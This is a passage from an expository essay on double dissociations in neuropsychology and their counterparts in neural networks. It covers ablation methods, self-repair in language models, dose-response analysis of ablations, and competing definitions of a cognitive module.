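Here r₁ and r₂ are the amounts of the resource the two patients have left. Patient 2 therefore can't do better than patient 1 on B. So Shallice looked for a crossover between patients, in which one does better on A and the other on B. The damaged copies P and Q from the background section meet this standard, since P did better on verb agreement and Q on addition. No single resource could produce their scores, whatever the shapes of the curves.

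Davies notes that cut-offs for impairment can't replace a comparison of the two patients' scores on each task, because the cut-offs may class one patient as impaired on a task and the other as unimpaired even when their scores on it don't differ significantly.

### Other explanations of a crossover

Premise 6 is that once a crossover has ruled out a single resource, only separate components are left. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives everyday counterexamples. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from small chemical differences, so it would be a mistake to infer a separate system for each. The argument's conclusion is literally true here, since something does differ between the two foods, but it is much less interesting than it sounds.

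Two tasks can also doubly dissociate when they use all the same components in different proportions. Chater's example is a javelin thrower and a shot-putter who have blisters on different parts of the hand from too much practice. Each is worse at their own event but can still manage the other's, although both events use the whole arm and hand. Suppose task A needs component M at 80% of full strength and component N at 20%, while task B needs M at 20% and N at 80%. An injury that reduces M to 50% abolishes A and spares B, and one that reduces N to 50% does the opposite.

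Back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation, even when the tasks use the components equally. Someone who injures their right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard with it. Someone who injures their legs can write on the board from a chair but can't pick fruit. A double dissociation can also occur in a system with no discrete components. Shallice himself pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different places form a double dissociation, though the visual field is continuous.

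Some early networks seemed to provide counterexamples too. In the late 1970s, Charles Wood damaged a small network that stored two patterns differing at only two units. Removing one of these units destroyed the memory of one pattern, and removing the other unit destroyed the memory of the other pattern. Shallice objected that no single brain cell is likely to matter that much. *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* (Ganis and Chater, 1991) reports that Shallice set two conditions for a fair counterexample. Each unit must have only a small influence on the output before the damage, and the researcher must not choose the damaged units by an elaborate procedure designed to give the desired result.

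Ganis and Chater built a network to meet these conditions. It computed a series of numbers by the rule

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

and drew a figure by plotting each number against the one before. The figure is a spiral if λ, which sets the strength of the feedback, is below 2, and a loop if λ is above 2. Large groups of units shared the work, so no single unit mattered much. Damage multiplied λ by some factor, which was below 1 if it destroyed mostly excitatory connections and could be above 1 if it destroyed mostly inhibitory ones. Suppose that the intact network draws spirals at 1.95 and loops at 2.05. If damage multiplies λ by 0.95, the setting for loops becomes 1.9475 and produces a spiral, so the network can no longer draw loops. A factor of 1.05 turns 1.95 into 2.0475, and the network can no longer draw spirals.

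This is a double dissociation without a separate part for either figure. It is compatible with the proof about resources because more feedback helps with loops but harms spirals, so feedback isn't a resource in the required sense. But the researchers designed this network around an equation with a sharp boundary between its two behaviours. Ganis and Chater concede that one such system doesn't show that a large class of biologically plausible systems would behave the same way. A more relevant test would use a network that had learned something people do.

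### Damaged reading networks

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually also confuse words that look alike. Hinton and Shallice (1991) reproduced this mixture of errors in a network, which *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes and extends. The network learned to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spellings. It had 28 units for letters in particular positions, 40 intermediate units, and 68 units for features of meaning such as "brown" or "found on farms". Another 60 units, called clean-up units, received signals from the feature units and sent signals back. Over several cycles, these signals pulled an inexact pattern of features towards the meaning of a known word, a stable end point called an attractor.

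After training, Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and counted the errors. The damaged network might respond to "cat" with "cot", which looks similar, "dog", which has a similar meaning, or "rat", which is similar in both ways. A neuropsychologist might attribute "cot" to a fault in recognising letters and "dog" to a fault in the store of meanings, and conclude that a patient who makes both errors has two impairments. In the network, almost every kind of damage produced all three types of error more often than chance, wherever it was. The only exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units.

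Damage to the connections running the other way, from the clean-up units to the meaning units, had a stranger effect. The network still got 75% of the food words right, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. In a patient, this might have been taken as evidence of a separate store of knowledge about food. But when the researchers trained a second version from different random starting weights and damaged the same connections, the effect did not appear. Premise 3 fails here because the two networks were organised differently, even though they had the same design and the same training words.

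Plaut and Shallice then turned to a dissociation between concrete words such as "tent" and abstract ones such as "fact". PW, a deep dyslexic patient, could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. This is a full crossover, because PW did better than CAV on concrete words and worse on abstract ones.

The new network had 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and 98 features of meaning. Plaut and Shallice gave the abstract words far fewer features, on the theory that their meanings are less rich. The network also had further layers that turned the meaning into a pronunciation. For each site and degree of damage, the researchers damaged the trained network 50 times at random and averaged the results. Some of these averages are:

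| Connections damaged | Severity (%) | Concrete words right (%) | Abstract words right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20 | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| Intermediate units to meaning | 10 | 54.8 | 26.6 |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70 | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 70 | 12.2 | 21.6 |

Damage to the direct path from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, as PW's injury did. Severe damage to the clean-up connections had the opposite effect, as CAV's injury did. The first and fourth rows form a crossover, so no single resource could explain both.

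Yet Plaut and Shallice had not built one part for concrete words and another for abstract ones. Their explanation is that concrete words, with their many features, strongly activate the clean-up units, which can often correct an inexact meaning caused by damage to the direct path. Abstract words activate these units weakly and depend more on the direct path, so damage to the clean-up connections affects them less. As this explanation predicts, most clean-up units in the intact network were close to fully on or fully off for a concrete word but stayed near the middle of their range for an abstract one. Plaut and Shallice had also expected the direct path alone to organise abstract words by meaning better than concrete ones, but they found the opposite.

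In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut studied how results from the same network varied among individual cases of equally severe damage, as well as the averages. According to the summary in Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson's *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (2024), damage between the letter and intermediate units mainly impaired abstract words, and damage between the meaning and clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. But random damage at either site could also produce the other pattern. A researcher who saw only one damaged network from each site might therefore have matched sites and deficits the wrong way round, and Plaut concluded that studies of single patients carry the same risk.

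Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent double dissociations in their own single-route network were due entirely to chance and were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that equally severe damage affects tasks A and B equally on average, but that the gap between the scores varies from case to case along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 damaged copies of a network, about 23 will then do at least 20 points better on A than on B, and about 23 will show the reverse. Published case studies of patients are likely to come from the tails, because those patients attract attention.

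Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment with a simpler design, which had only letter units, meaning units and connections among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of either the connections from letters to meaning or those among the meaning units. Removing connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite. Removing connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words disproportionately. The part of Plaut's result that bears most directly on premise 6 is that damage to a single site can produce both patterns, and this was replicated only for the connections from letters to meaning. The standard was also lenient, because a copy counted as showing a deficit for one type of word if its output was even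 slightly further from the target for that type.

### What happens in larger networks

In 1995, however, John Bullinaria and Chater found double dissociations in small networks but only single dissociations as the networks became larger and spread their processing over more units. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) explains this using networks that learn both regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular items, which don't.

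The training examples for regular items all push the weights in compatible directions, so the network learns these items faster, and the sum of the weighted inputs at each output unit ends up further from the point at which the answer becomes wrong. Bullinaria counts an output as correct if this sum is beyond 2.2 in the right direction (an activation above 0.9 or below 0.1). Suppose the sum is 6 for a regular item and 3 for an irregular one. In a large network, removing a random share of the connections shrinks both sums by about the same factor. The irregular item fails once the factor drops below 0.73 (2.2/3), and the regular one only below 0.37 (2.2/6). This is another case of the resource artefact, with the size of the sum as the resource, because a wide range of damage destroys irregular items but spares regular ones, and no amount does the reverse.

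In a small network, a total of 3 might consist of 9 from one hidden unit and −6 from the rest. Removing that unit leaves −6, which reverses the answer, and which items suffer depends on chance. Bullinaria therefore compares each contribution with the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were much larger than the total, but with 100 hidden units very few were. He concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its dissociations are reliable. Removing random hidden units, removing random connections, shrinking all the weights and adding noise to them all led to similar results.

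This seems to contradict Plaut, but Bullinaria thinks they disagree only about the word "module". Plaut's two sites differ in how much they contribute to each type of word, so it is unsurprising that damaging them has opposite effects. Plaut says the network has no modules, but others could call the two sites modules. Bullinaria suggests that everyone avoid the term.

That addresses the averages, but not the cases in which damage at one site produced either pattern. Bullinaria's own warning about small networks may explain those. He reports that each intermediate and clean-up layer in the Plaut and Shallice network had only ten units, so a random cut could easily remove something very important for a few words. This would also fit the results of Malharin and colleagues. A word in their network switches on at most four letter units, one for each position, so each connection from a letter carries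 a large part of the input. The 113 meaning units are all connected to one another, and damage there gave less variable results and only one pattern. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by enlarging either network, though the experiment would be straightforward.

Bullinaria also found an exception to his earlier result with Chater. Networks learn regular items better than irregular ones, but they also learn frequent items better than rare ones. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that irregular past tenses survived damage better than regular ones in her network, and Bullinaria attributes this to her presenting the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. In his own simulations, he varied how much more often the irregular items appeared during training. When they appeared around 30 times as often, mild damage harmed mostly regular items and severe damage harmed mostly irregular ones. This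 is the reversal that crossing curves produce with one kind of damage. By combining two kinds, removing hidden units and removing connections, he could obtain a true crossover in a large network that had no separate parts for the two kinds of item.

He had to balance regularity against frequency very carefully to get it, and asks whether this could happen in real life. It might in language, since irregular forms tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often. A study of regular and irregular verbs in patients could therefore easily be comparing rare words with frequent ones.

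### Choosing between explanations

McClelland and Lupyan reject what they call the standard logic, for both adults and children. This logic treats a double dissociation between two categories defined by the experimenter, such as living things and artefacts, as evidence that each category has its own module. They argue that items in different categories usually differ in other ways too, and that a single system may rely more on one part for items with one property and more on another part for items with a different property. Plaut's network illustrates this for damage after training, and their own past-tense networks do so for faults present from the start. In Plaut's network, the relevant property was the number of features. If that explanation is right, the dissociation between concrete and abstract words should shrink or disappear when both have the same number of features.

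These examples refute premise 6 as a general rule. Davies replies that cognitive neuropsychology never depended on such a rule. He says researchers infer separate components as the best explanation of the evidence, not the only possible one, as in any other science. Network models have given researchers more explanations to compare. A double dissociation still favours some theories over others, but how strongly depends on how well the rival theories explain the same patients and other evidence about the task. Davies thinks that facts about where the injuries were, which Teuber had required and his successors dropped, can strengthen the case.

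Bullinaria describes a classic pair of patients from research on reading aloud. KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists inferred from this double dissociation that people have two routes for reading aloud, one that applies rules and another that looks up whole words. Bullinaria found that a network with a single route, when damaged, behaves like KT but not like WB. It even pronounces irregular words as if they were regular, as KT did. KT's impairment therefore gives little reason to believe in two routes, though WB's gives more.

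Chater argues that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it, as KF's memory shows. In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. If so, anyone with badly impaired short-term memory should also have had trouble forming long-term memories. HM's losses were compatible with this theory, but KF's were not, and when Shallice first heard about KF he said that such a patient was theoretically impossible. This one case was the main evidence against the theory. A difference in difficulty between the tasks could not explain the result, because the theory predicted that the task KF could still do would need everything that the impaired one needed, and more.

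If a crossover between two damaged systems is too large and too consistent to be chance, then at least two things in the system can vary separately, and the two tasks depend on them differently. These may be two components, two unevenly shared pathways, two positions in a continuous map, two ways of damaging the same units (as in Bullinaria's exception), or two directions of change in one setting (as with the loops and spirals).

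Researchers can narrow these possibilities by damaging each site many times, which is rarely possible with patients but easy with networks. If the tails of a bell curve are responsible, both patterns should appear at both sites, whereas sites that contribute differently should each have a typical pattern, as in the averages from Plaut and Shallice's network. For copies P and Q, researchers would need to check that removals of the same size elsewhere in the model don't produce similar scores, and that the result holds for sums and sentences matched in frequency and length. Even then, the two tests would show at most that addition depends more on the part removed from P than verb agreement does. That part might be just as important for telling the time or spelling, which neither test measured.

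## Ablation as deliberate damage

Researchers can switch off any part of a network, repeat the test and switch the part back on, whereas nobody can choose where a stroke falls or undo it. They have to choose a number to replace the part's output, because the rest of the network still receives one. What the experiment tests depends on which of the usual replacements they choose.

### Four ways to replace an activation

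Suppose a language model judges whether statements are true. Its margin is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", where a logit is a token's raw score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is 4.0 on "Paris is the capital of France". One neuron has an activation of 3.0 on this statement and 1.0 on the paired false statement, "Rome is the capital of France", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the margin. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that nothing later in the network responds to the neuron.

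| Intervention on the true statement | Activation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Zero ablation | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean ablation | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Resample ablation, value from another true statement | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Resample ablation, value from another false statement | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Patching from the false partner | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Zero ablation measures the effect of the neuron adding nothing. The loss of 1.5 includes 0.5 that the neuron also adds when the statement is false, so it overstates how much the neuron helps to distinguish true statements from false ones. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a reference set of texts, and measures how much the result depends on departures from that average. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation from another text chosen at random, and measures how much the result depends on the neuron's response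 to this particular text. Researchers have to average over many draws because a single draw can produce a loss of almost nothing or nearly a full point.

In activation patching, the researcher replaces one of the model's activations with the corresponding one from a deliberately chosen second text. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and then repeats the Germany run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Patching therefore measures how much of the difference between the two texts passes through one component.

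The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Inserting the false statement's activation into the run on the true one tests whether the neuron is necessary for the right answer, while the reverse patch tests whether it is sufficient to restore "True" with everything before it unchanged. If either of two neurons can produce the answer alone, removing one has no effect, but restoring either is enough. If the answer needs both, removing either destroys it, and restoring only one has no effect. The ablations by Kim and colleagues tested necessity, whereas calling a set of components a circuit implies that they are sufficient.

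Researchers can't answer any of these questions just by watching a neuron's activity. They often train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read some property of the text from a network's activations, but a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

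A probe can still guide an intervention. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, an earlier language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained probes to find the directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it, then moved the model's activity to the wrong side along those directions and left everything else unchanged. If agreement errors then change as grammar predicts, the model was using the boundary information. Intervening on directions also helps with a weakness of single-neuron ablation. One neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so switching it off disturbs them all.

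### Damage that misleads

Zero ablation can easily put a network in a state that it never meets in use. If the activation of the neuron in the example never falls below 1.0, training has not prepared the later layers for a 0. Ablation can also change the scale of everything else. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm in many models) divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for a head with nothing after it except this step:

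change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the right token. Suppose the old logit is 15, the direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the old logit adds 0.30, and losing the direct effect subtracts 0.51 (0.5 × 1.02), so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change of scale offsets more than half the loss. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the logit of the right token, even though the head itself had been adding to that logit. A result that appears under all three methods is therefore more reliable than one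 that appears only under zero ablation.

Some neurons are so important to the whole network that removing them looks like the loss of whichever ability the researcher tests. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. (They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers.) They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and tasks in several languages, and kept the neurons among the most active on all four. They then set a growing share of these "keystone" neurons to zero until the model failed. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

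| Model and neurons set to zero | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Multilingual (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 82.1 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| 126 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 126 random neurons | 82.4 | 63.8 | 85.6 | 65.1 |

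The 90 neurons are 0.0072% of those in the Llama model. With their activations set to zero, the model scored 0 on every test, so a researcher who had tested only mathematics might have wrongly called them mathematics neurons. The general-knowledge test is multiple-choice, so even guessing should score well above 0, and the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Setting the activations to zero does not fully explain these scores, because the model also scored 0 on every test when Ji and colleagues held the neurons at their average activation instead.

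In the control in the last row of the table, removing 126 random neurons lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 30 points and barely changed its other scores. Anybody who didn't know that the neurons were chosen at random would take this for a selective impairment. The mathematics score may have dropped simply because one wrong step can spoil a long worked solution. Researchers need to test many random sets to find out how often chance produces such a profile.

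Equal size is not equal severity, either. Ninety random neurons hardly disturb the Llama model, so they can't show whether a more harmful ablation is selective. For that, the comparison has to be with other damage that disturbs the model equally. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, attempted this in a search for counterparts of pure alexia, in which people lose reading but can still write, and pure agraphia, the reverse. The study ablated one head, attention layer or feed-forward layer at a time. It measured severity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. This measure favours neither reading nor writing. The two ability scores were:

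comprehension = a − b
production = a − c

Here a is the log probability of the correct written form, b is that of a wrong competitor, and c is that of the model's top-ranked token. Production is zero when the model would write the correct form.

Saldaña Ulloa withdrew an index of how selectively each ablation harmed one ability. The index was the difference between the two kinds of damage after rescaling. In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. For any two quantities x and y, the covariance of x − y with x + y equals the variance of x minus the variance of y, so if x varies far more than y, the difference mostly tracks the total. Three versions of the index correlated with total damage at 0.88 to 0.97 in absolute value, and they marked the most destructive ablations as "selective". Converting the damage to ranks fixed this, but a difference between ranks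 can't exceed 1, and random shuffling already produced values up to 0.96, so no ablation could stand out.

The second withdrawn measure was the correlation between damage to comprehension and damage to production across ablations of matched severity. It was between 0.22 and 0.48 in three models, but the two scores share a term, which can make them fall together even when the abilities don't. Comprehension is a − b and production is a − c. If a, b and c are −2, −5 and −1, comprehension is 3 and production is −1. An ablation that only lowers a to −3 reduces both scores by 1. Changes in a accounted for 96% of the variation in production damage and 57% of the variation in comprehension damage. The correlation fell to 0.13 when the shared term was removed algebraically, and was indistinguishable from chance when it was removed by regression.

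An earlier version of the test had an even simpler fault. A model that writes a one-token word has ranked it above every other token, including the competitor, so it can't produce the word without also being scored as comprehending it. Matching for severity was a sound precaution, but it couldn't make the two scores independent.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because later components offset some of the loss. Wang and colleagues reported this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, help write the right name, "Mary", to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name normally leads the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and that ablating all three heads changes this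 margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, when they ablated whole layers. They named it the Hydra effect, after the many-headed monster of Greek myth. Both discoveries came from narrow sets of prompts, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined:

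self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributed 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually partial and always erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from small sets of feed-forward neurons, which vary from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally cancel part of the head's output, and they cancel less when the head is ablated.

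Self-repair makes it harder to infer what a part does from the impairment its removal causes. If a network can still do a task after an ablation, the removed part may still have contributed heavily to that task in the intact network. The damaged network may also do the task differently from the intact one. This casts doubt on the assumption, which Caramazza set out for patients, that damage doesn't reorganise what is left.

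Backups are hard to find one at a time. Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, can produce the answer, and a third head, C, does nothing. Ablating B alone has no effect, and neither does ablating C. Once A is gone, however, ablating B destroys the answer and ablating C still does nothing. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score:

score of a head = effect of ablating it after A is removed − effect of ablating it while A is present

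They removed the three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads by this score, and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablation gave 0.603, the best method that uses only the intact model gave 0.665, and the new score gave 0.941.

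Gong and colleagues also controlled for severity. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in the harm they did, the disturbance they caused to the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead gave an AUC of about 0.40, so an equally large disturbance alone does not expose the backups. When the researchers removed the name movers and froze the highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, which confirms that these heads carry the repair. The method requires knowing the primary heads in advance. Its ranking is also imperfect at the top, with an average precision of 0.557, where 1 would mean that the eight backups took the first eight places.

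### Opposition before the damage

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components behind self-repair already respond, in the intact network, to the signal that ablation removes, and typically work against it, rather than standing idle as the word "backup" suggests. On this account, removing the signal also removes the opposition to it. A single ablation can't settle the matter, because a component that switches on after damage and one that always responds in proportion to its input may give the same result. Ahmad and colleagues therefore applied the damage in graded doses.

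They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, each statement paired with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If v is the activation that the researcher gives a core neuron, the dose is:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two paired statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement. For the invented neuron with activations of 3.0 and 1.0, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so λ is v − 2. The dose λ is +1 in the intact network, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 after a complete swap with the partner. Mean ablation in the earlier table is a dose of +0.2, and the two resample draws are +0.8 and −0.8. Zero ablation is a dose of −2,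 which goes beyond a complete swap. Researchers who think of all these methods as "removing" the neuron are therefore giving different doses without choosing them.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later neuron or other direction. E is how much the margin for the right verdict falls when that component takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both cases. A positive E means that it supports the right verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. They found that:

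E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is its fixed response to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, on true statements, own is −1.78 and γ is −1.16, so the formula gives −2.94 for the intact network and −1.78 at a dose of 0. Neutralising the core therefore reduces this neuron's opposition to the verdict by 1.16, and the verdict weakens less than it otherwise would. Someone who compared only the networks before and after would conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the damage, although it was only opposing the verdict less.

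Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These slopes show that the directions respond to the dose, but not that the response is linear. Straight lines fitted to doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted later measurements at +0.5 and −0.5 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect). A curve through the same three points predicted those measurements better, so the straight line is only a good approximation.

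In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the name movers could influence followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of these seven were backup heads, and two other backup heads showed no reliable response. The strongest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever the model is about to predict. No backup head had a slope steeper than −0.13.

Ahmad and colleagues claim a single explanation for self-repair, but their evidence is narrower than that. Outside GPT-2 Small, they tested only one task, with a one-word answer, and they chose the later components because these promote or suppress words connected with truth. The response is linear only between −1 and +1 and levels off outside that range, so the linear relationship doesn't cover a zero ablation that lands at −2. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but they swapped signals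 rather than deleting them, and they accept that normalisation matters more for deletions. The larger share that Rushing and Nanda reported may therefore still hold, which would make normalisation a second mechanism.

Gong and colleagues also concede that a component with almost no response in the intact model might switch on only after damage. They prove that such a backup could exist and that no single-component measurement on the intact model would reveal it. Their experiments do not show that the eight known backups work this way, because a counterweight's effect can also grow when the name movers are removed. Applying several doses could distinguish the two, since a true switch would stay flat and then rise. If the dose account is right, Caramazza's assumption still holds in these cases, because each remaining component responds to its input by the same rule as before. The drop in score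 after ablation would still understate how much the removed part normally contributes.

### The transistor that stops one game

A selective loss can be misleading even if the damage is realistic, the comparisons are fair and no backup component takes over. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a classical computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. Removing a single transistor could stop one video game while others still ran. Yet no transistor is specific to that game, because the chip performs general operations that any program can use.

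In an invented example, the chip adds eight-digit binary numbers, and one transistor passes a carry into the highest digit, which is worth 128. Without that transistor, 100 + 50 comes out as 22 instead of 150. Game 1 uses a sum like this to find its next instruction, so it jumps to the wrong place and stops. Games 2 and 3 never use that carry, so they run normally. Removing a transistor in another circuit might stop only game 2. The two removals would then form a perfect double dissociation, the same on every repetition and equal in severity, since each stops one game in three.

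The error comes from describing the part by the tasks that happened to be in the test. Calling it "the transistor for game 1" implies that every other program will run without it. If it is instead "the transistor that carries into the highest digit", then any program that needs that carry should go wrong without it, whether the program is a game or a payroll system. Deciding between the two descriptions requires running new programs, because both fit the results from the original three games.

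In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few that have trouble only with their displays. The video card is damaged in every computer she selects, so she concludes that it is necessary for the display. Her evidence has the same form as the evidence about the transistor, but the computer's builders did make the video card specifically for the display. Still, knowing where the card is doesn't explain how it produces a picture.

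For the damaged copy P, which lost addition but kept verb agreement, a researcher would also have to guess what operation the missing part performed. If it carried digits, P should still be able to add 42 + 35, which needs no carry, but should fail to count from 99 to 100.

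## What counts as a module

Suppose the part missing from copy P did handle carrying, and P lost only the sums that need a carry. Whether that part was a module still depends on the definition, because researchers use the word in at least four senses. Unless qualified, "module" here means a part whose removal destroys one function and does little damage to others.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the term prominent with a book in 1983. He gave nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains roughly as follows:

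1. It deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences.
2. It works automatically. A native speaker can't hear English as mere noise.
3. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps.
4. It is fast, taking half a second or less.
5. It is informationally encapsulated, which means that it can't use information stored elsewhere while it works.
6. Its outputs are shallow, meaning cheap to compute and not very specific ("dog", but not "proton").
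7. It has a fixed neural architecture.
8. It breaks down in characteristic ways.
9. It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

A system is a module in Fodor's sense if it has most of these marks to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation is the most important. The usual example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the visual system apparently can't use what the person knows.

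Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but that reasoning was not, because anything a person knows may bear on what to believe next. Even in perception, encapsulation is controversial. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", people hear "wheel" if the sentence continues "is on the axle" and "peel" if it continues "is on the orange". Hearing a speech sound therefore seems to draw on the meaning of the sentence.

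Later writers used less demanding criteria for a module. Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation and required only that a module can be impaired separately and that other systems can't monitor its inner workings. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, treated functional specialisation as the central criterion and complained that critics of modularity failed to engage with it.

A selective impairment is direct evidence for only the eighth of Fodor's marks, characteristic patterns of breakdown. Encapsulation and selective impairment can each occur without the other. In a transformer, the table that turns each token into a vector is encapsulated because it uses only the token and its own stored numbers, but deleting it would ruin every ability. An attention head has no built-in encapsulation because it reads from a stream to which all earlier components have written, yet removing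 it might harm only one ability.

### Near-decomposability and clusters

Herbert Simon's notion of a module came from the study of complex systems in general. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) discussed physical, biological and social systems together. In a later commentary with Mie Augier, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if interaction is much denser and faster within its components than between them. According to Psych Safety's summary of the 1962 paper, his example was heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

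Suppose one room has two cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and the next room has two cubicles at 10 degrees. The partitions between cubicles are thin, so the first pair soon settles at 20 degrees. The wall between the rooms is thick, so all four cubicles reach 15 degrees only much later. We can predict this slow exchange from the average temperature of each room alone, and over a short period we can study either room as if the other did not exist.

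Network scientists often look only at the wiring. They treat units as nodes and connections as edges, and search for groups with many edges inside and few between. The physicist Mark Newman's measure, Q, compares the share of edges inside the groups with the share expected if the edges were placed at random and each node kept its number of connections:

Q = sum over all groups of [e/m − (d/2m)²]

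Here m is the number of edges in the whole network, e is the number inside the group, and d is the total number of connections that the group's nodes have. Take six nodes, with A, B and C all joined to one another, D, E and F all joined to one another, and one edge from C to D. There are seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it, and its nodes have 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 connections, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

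A worse grouping puts A, B and D in one group and C, E and F in the other. Each group then has only one edge inside it, and the result is −0.21. Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0. In a neural network, researchers can use the sizes of the weights instead of counting edges.

### Meeting one definition and failing another

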